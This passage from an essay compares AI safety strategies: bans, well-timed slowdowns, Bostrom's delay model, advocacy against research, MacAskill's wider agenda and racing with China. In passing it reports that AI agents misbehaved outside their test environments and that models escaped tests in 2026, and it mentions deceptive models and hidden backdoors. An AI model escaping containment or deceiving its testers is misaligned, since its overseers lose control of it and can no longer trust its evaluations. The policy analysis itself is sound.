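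This position depends heavily on alignment being very hard. It depends less on optimism about governments, since a treaty with a 2% chance of success is still the best plan if every other plan has almost no chance. It also doesn't require believing that extinction is nearly certain. Dickens, who considers a moratorium the best outcome, thinks someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% should push for safety measures about as hard as someone who puts it at 95%. He considers even a century's delay small compared with the loss of every later generation, though he admits he hasn't worked the argument out in detail.

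The best reply is that a ban might break down or might last too long. Bostrom points out that if a treaty stops AI development while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could leap ahead dangerously when the treaty ends. A loosely enforced ban would leave the work to secret programmes and the least cooperative states, while strict enforcement might require a worldwide system of control that outlives its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with the risk of a sudden leap by banning research on algorithms as well, but inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data centre. No country has tried such a ban, so there is no direct evidence of how often it would go wrong.

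### Prepare for a slowdown when it matters most

Todd would rather not bet on a contested view. He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, whether or not you think AI needs an indefinite pause, and then for the most neglected of those. His eleven priorities are:

1. speeding up alignment and control research
2. testing what AI can do and tracking computing power
3. agreeing on red lines and building an off-switch
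4. preparing for an international slowdown
5. keeping any one person, company or country from dominating
6. securing AI companies against theft
7. preventing engineered pandemics
8. preparing for problems after AGI, such as the treatment of digital minds
9. preparing to use AI itself for all of this
10. informing the public and training more people
11. improving the list

Independent testing is an example of how his method works. AI companies don't have to tell the government what their models can do, so a company could secretly start an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. People who want a ban and people who want America to stay ahead of China both need to know if a company is close to that point.

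Todd doubts that a complete and indefinite pause is feasible, and isn't sure it would be desirable. He thinks one extra year would be much easier to get and could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI became able to speed up its own development. Ideally, an intelligence explosion would take ten years instead of the 3 to 12 months it might take by default. He thinks a slowdown is unlikely now, but a shock such as an escaped AI could change that. So he wants people to work out the details in advance, including how countries would check each other's compliance, and to build contacts between Chinese and Western researchers.

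People who want a ban now can reply that governments may not recognise the right moment. Dickens recalls thinking in February 2020 that it was silly to declare a COVID emergency in San Francisco, because the city had no cases. He fears that companies will keep fixing small alignment failures, and that everyone will assume such failures are fixable until a system arrives that nobody can fix. Campaigners can recover from starting too early, but not from starting too late. Bostrom sees a risk in acting early as well, since people who sit through a pointless pause may refuse the next one. Both worries are reasonable, and preparing now for a later slowdown reduces both, provided somebody also decides in advance what would trigger it.

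Todd's list is less useful for choosing between careers, because it doesn't rank the eleven priorities. It may also be too cautious for someone who thinks alignment is hopeless, since measures most people can accept may not be enough to stop a catastrophe.

### Is advocacy the neglected part?

Dickens argued more narrowly, in a 2025 report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which didn't adopt his views, that research reduces risk only when companies or governments use it, and that too few people were trying to make them do so. By one estimate from LinkedIn data, there were three governance researchers for every governance advocate. By a rougher estimate, efforts to get safety measures adopted received less than a tenth as much funding as research.

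He also thought the community was doing too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving soon. In his view, most safety work is most useful if transformative AI is at least 20 years away, but he put the chance of its arriving within five years at 25–75%. (The report's summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, gives the timeframe as five to ten years.) The range is very wide, but his argument doesn't need a precise figure, because he thought work on short timelines would be neglected even if the chance were only 10%.

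Two of Dickens's four favourite projects were to brief policymakers about extinction and to write bills for them. Many legislators would vote for a safety law but will never draft one, and specialist lawyers can do most of the drafting. ControlAI has since drafted a bill for the British MP Alex Sobel. The other two projects concerned animals. Dickens guessed that even an AI aligned with human wishes had a 20% chance of being bad for animals, yet work on that problem received far less than 20% of the money that AI safety did. One remedy would be to persuade companies to train their models to consider animal welfare.

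Dickens thought neither research nor policy was likely to prevent extinction, but he was more hopeful about policy. He believed that researchers were nowhere near solving alignment, but that the public supported safety rules and there was a good chance Congress would be friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections.

The main weakness of Dickens's case is that a shortage of workers doesn't show that more of them would achieve much. There may be few because the work has little effect. Dickens, who says he has no background in policy, cites a 2009 book on American lobbying in which most factors couldn't predict who won. One of the best predictors was how many former officials a group employed, which weakens the case for a movement that relies on volunteers. His picture of the funding may also be out of date. Public First has since spent heavily on the 2026 elections, although that money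 paid for campaigning rather than for briefings or draft laws.

Dickens takes seriously the risk that advocacy will backfire. He thinks past campaigners did harm by saying how powerful AI would be, which encouraged some listeners to start AI companies and others to call for a race with China. To avoid this, he would stress that AI will be dangerous whoever builds it. People he respects believe that advocacy does harm by default. He doesn't understand why, but says he may be missing something.

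### Research as insurance against bad politics

People who put research first tend to doubt that outsiders can steer politics. Legislators can remove the useful part of a campaign's bill before passing it, whereas a researcher can at least check whether a new test catches more dangerous behaviour than the old one. People who hold this view needn't oppose political work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* would try for global coordination and also invest in safety in case everyone rushes ahead. The commenter's only real disagreement with campaigners was that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop by itself.

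Some people go further and argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research too, because alignment researchers learn most from the newest models and increasingly use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer this argument in *Against racing to AGI* by supposing that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models then lasts half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use its help. They will probably know less about safety at every level of capability than they would have without the race.

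Much safety research is also about finding out when to stop. If a test shows that a model is deceptive and the company releases it anyway, the test has achieved nothing. So good tests and the power of companies or governments to hold a model back make each other more valuable. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop without a new law, which is encouraging for someone on its safety team. But by then its agents had already misbehaved outside their test environment, and with a more capable model, stopping at that point could be too late.

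A researcher who accepts all this can still stay in research. If only a few hundred people can do the research well and many more can write to a legislator, the researcher should probably leave most of the letter-writing to others.

### Is preventing takeover enough?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks the usual agenda is too narrow. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, a president could still use perfectly obedient AI to seize power, companies could still sell AI that manipulates voters, and people might create digital minds that suffer without anyone noticing. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wants about 15% of people in the movement to work mainly on problems outside its traditional causes, with the share rising to 30% or more.

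He believes one more person working on these problems will generally do more good than one more in technical safety or safety governance, because so few people work on them. Technical safety has training programmes, and some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares, but most of the problems he recommends offer almost no way to start working on them. He says a typical 20-year-old student in 2025 would need about three years to become useful in AI safety. If AI arrives in the early 2030s, that student would have only a few years to work on safety, whereas questions about power or the rights of AI systems would still matter afterwards.

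MacAskill concedes that his argument looks weak to anyone who thinks takeover is very likely. He also warns that these fields can't absorb many people yet, so most interested people should do something else for now and be ready to switch. That makes his agenda hard to act on for someone looking for a job this year.

Dickens argues that there isn't much point in starting on this agenda now if advanced AI can help solve these problems. If it can't, and AI is only a few years away, there's little hope of solving them in time. Either way, he would rather slow AI down. His argument is persuasive for questions such as whether digital minds are conscious, but less so for coups, because AI's help in preventing a coup would come too late if someone had already used AI to seize power. MacAskill suggests starting with agreements that AI should obey the law and with audits for hidden backdoors, both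 of which people could work on today.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, the writer Wei Dai objected that some of the problems might need a pause of several decades, and feared that people who had built careers on their own solutions would be reluctant to admit it. MacAskill favours a pause when AI reaches human level, but he expects short pauses to bring most of the benefit. He thinks stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year does at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier.

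Dai's answer was that humanity may have to solve several problems at once. Let the chance of solving one of them with a pause of $x$ years be

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}.$$

This formula gives 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If a good future requires solving four such problems, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of solving all four is $f(x)^4$, or about 6%, 32% and 59%. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why two people can agree that each problem gets easier with time and still disagree about how long a pause should be.

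### What does waiting cost?

Bostrom's paper makes the most careful case against a long delay. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, mostly within decades, and superintelligence might cure ageing. His central premise is person-affecting, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for later work.

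He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it now raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. The result owes a lot to those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

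Waiting may be better still, because safety research can reduce the risk. If the risk starts at $p$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, Bostrom's simplest model gives a best delay of

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

years, where $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1{,}400$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, you launch at once.

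| Risk at the start | Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The first row follows from the premise, though it looks reckless. If a year's wait barely reduces the risk, the people who die during that year have gained almost nothing from it. The recommended wait is somewhat longer in versions of the model where people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives.

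Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. The length of the pause should depend on the test results.

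Much of this changes if future people count. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of them. Among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least

$$\frac{62 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The figure drops to about 0.07 points if you count the 90 billion people the Pennsylvania student considered at stake. This calculation treats every death as equally bad, which Bostrom's models don't, but it shows how much his conclusion depends on leaving those people out. Dickens also thinks the risk of extinction easily outweighs the harm from a few decades' delay, unless you heavily discount future generations. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

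Todd and Bostrom start from different concerns, but both expect a pause to do the most good late in development. Larsen and colleagues thought so too in 2022. Their agreement is a reason to take the idea seriously, though they all assume that somebody will be able to stop then. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to pause by using up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months.

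### Would China win?

Others want to build AGI quickly because they fear who else might build it. Their argument depends on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four for much of their paper and still conclude that racing is a mistake.

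The paper begins with a game as a supporter of racing would see it. The table gives one country's payoffs, with the paper's revised figures in brackets.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 (revised to 3) | 2 (revised to 1) |

With the original payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The revised payoff for both sides racing is lower because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover, gradual loss of control and a war to stop the leader. The revised payoff for racing alone is also lower because a lead may not bring domination. The rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

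After those changes, you gain nothing by racing against a rival who holds back. But you still do better by racing against one who races, so on these numbers alone racing is never the worse choice. The case against racing therefore depends on changing what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its opponents to do the same, and that inspections and penalties can make restraint safer. They also consider threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but worry that a country might wrongly believe its rival was training a dangerous model and fire missiles at the data centre.

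The evidence on China is mixed. A 2025 study found no sign in China's public statements or investments that it was racing to AGI. But DeepSeek needed only a few months to release a model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. That makes it doubtful that America could build a lead big enough to dominate anyone, and means that America could quickly lose its lead by pausing alone. Both points favour an agreement over racing or a one-sided pause. President Trump, however, has said that public anger about AI could make the United States "lose a war" with China over dominance in AI, according to The National.

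### How could action now do harm?

One danger is that AI safety becomes a partisan cause. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", which gives his supporters a reason to dismiss them. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed the American bill to ban superintelligence. But Democrats and Republicans both filled a Washington conference on regulating AI that September, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Casar called for a ban there, while Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, talked about unemployment and the dignity of work. Other Republicans have signed letters or worked on bills, which also suggests that the issue hasn't split completely along party lines. Still, someone who worries about jobs may well vote against a treaty on superintelligence, so campaigners can't assume that Roy would support one.

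Campaigners could also win bad rules that are hard to remove. Bostrom imagines companies filling in forms while the real danger grows. Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, defines superintelligence so broadly that it might cover models that already exist. Mark MacCarthy, a regulation expert at Georgetown University, wants compulsory safety testing but told The National that blanket mandates might do more harm than good. He blames the recent incidents on careless design and testing rather than advances in AI, but careless testing is surely more dangerous when the model is better at hacking.

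Dickens is less worried, because legislators can amend a weak law. He briefly reviewed past cases and found examples in both directions, but thought weak rules led to strong ones more often than not. California loosely fits that pattern, since it passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The closest thing to a lock-in during 2025 was the failed moratorium on state AI laws, which came from opponents of regulation. The new laws are too recent for anyone to tell whether they will help or hinder.

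False alarms could damage the community's credibility. Someone who correctly gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030 will still look foolish four times out of five. The Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell while warnings increased, which is consistent with people getting tired of the warnings. But events in 2026 made some earlier warnings look more credible. After models escaped from their test environments, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all publicly supported slowing down. Campaigners can protect some of their credibility by warning about things people can check within a year or two, such as whether models break out of tests, and by saying how likely the worst outcome is instead of saying it will happen.

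Finally, regulation may help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Neil Chilson, a technology official in Trump's first administration, pointed out that AT&T asked for regulation in 1913 and got a monopoly that lasted 70 years. He was implying that AI companies that endorse guardrails want the same. MacCarthy thinks the comparison is inaccurate. Anthropic's support for Public First is some evidence for Chilson's suspicion, since safety rules would burden less careful rivals more. The RAISE Act is evidence against it, because the version that New York's legislature passed didn't cover small developers. OpenAI's president also gave money to defeat the bill's sponsor, which suggests he didn't expect such laws to protect his company. A campaigner can check a bill for this problem by asking whether a start-up could afford to comply.

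### Which beliefs change the ranking?

Changing one belief can change what a person should do first. Suppose a researcher expects AGI in 2028 and thinks alignment is manageable. She should probably work on tests and safeguards that a company can use next year. If she still expects AGI in 2028 but comes to believe that alignment is nearly hopeless, she has a reason to campaign for a halt. If she then decides that governments will do nothing until there's a disaster, she should prepare the plans they will need when one happens.

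In this table, "soon" means within about five years, and the names show whose advice comes closest to each row.

| AGI arrives | Alignment is | Governments are | A delay is | Action favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Very hard | Persuadable | Very valuable | Campaign for an international ban, brief legislators and draft bills (MIRI, ControlAI, Dickens) |
| Soon | Very hard | Unmoved without a shock | Very valuable | Design inspections, off-switches and emergency plans for use after a shock |
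| Soon | Manageable | Persuadable | Most valuable late | Support independent testing and alignment research, and prepare a short, well-timed slowdown (Todd) |
| Soon | Manageable | Likely to make things worse | Of little value | Work on evaluations, control and security at AI companies (research-first strategists) |
| Soon or later | Manageable | Clumsy | Costly, because only people now alive count | Reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it (Bostrom) |
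| Later | Very hard | Persuadable | Valuable | Train researchers, fund basic alignment theory and lay the groundwork for a treaty |
| Later | Very hard | Unmoved | Valuable | Fund basic alignment theory and build public support until governments change |
| Later | Manageable | Persuadable | Useful in small amounts | Work on concentrated power, AI welfare and other problems besides takeover (MacAskill) |
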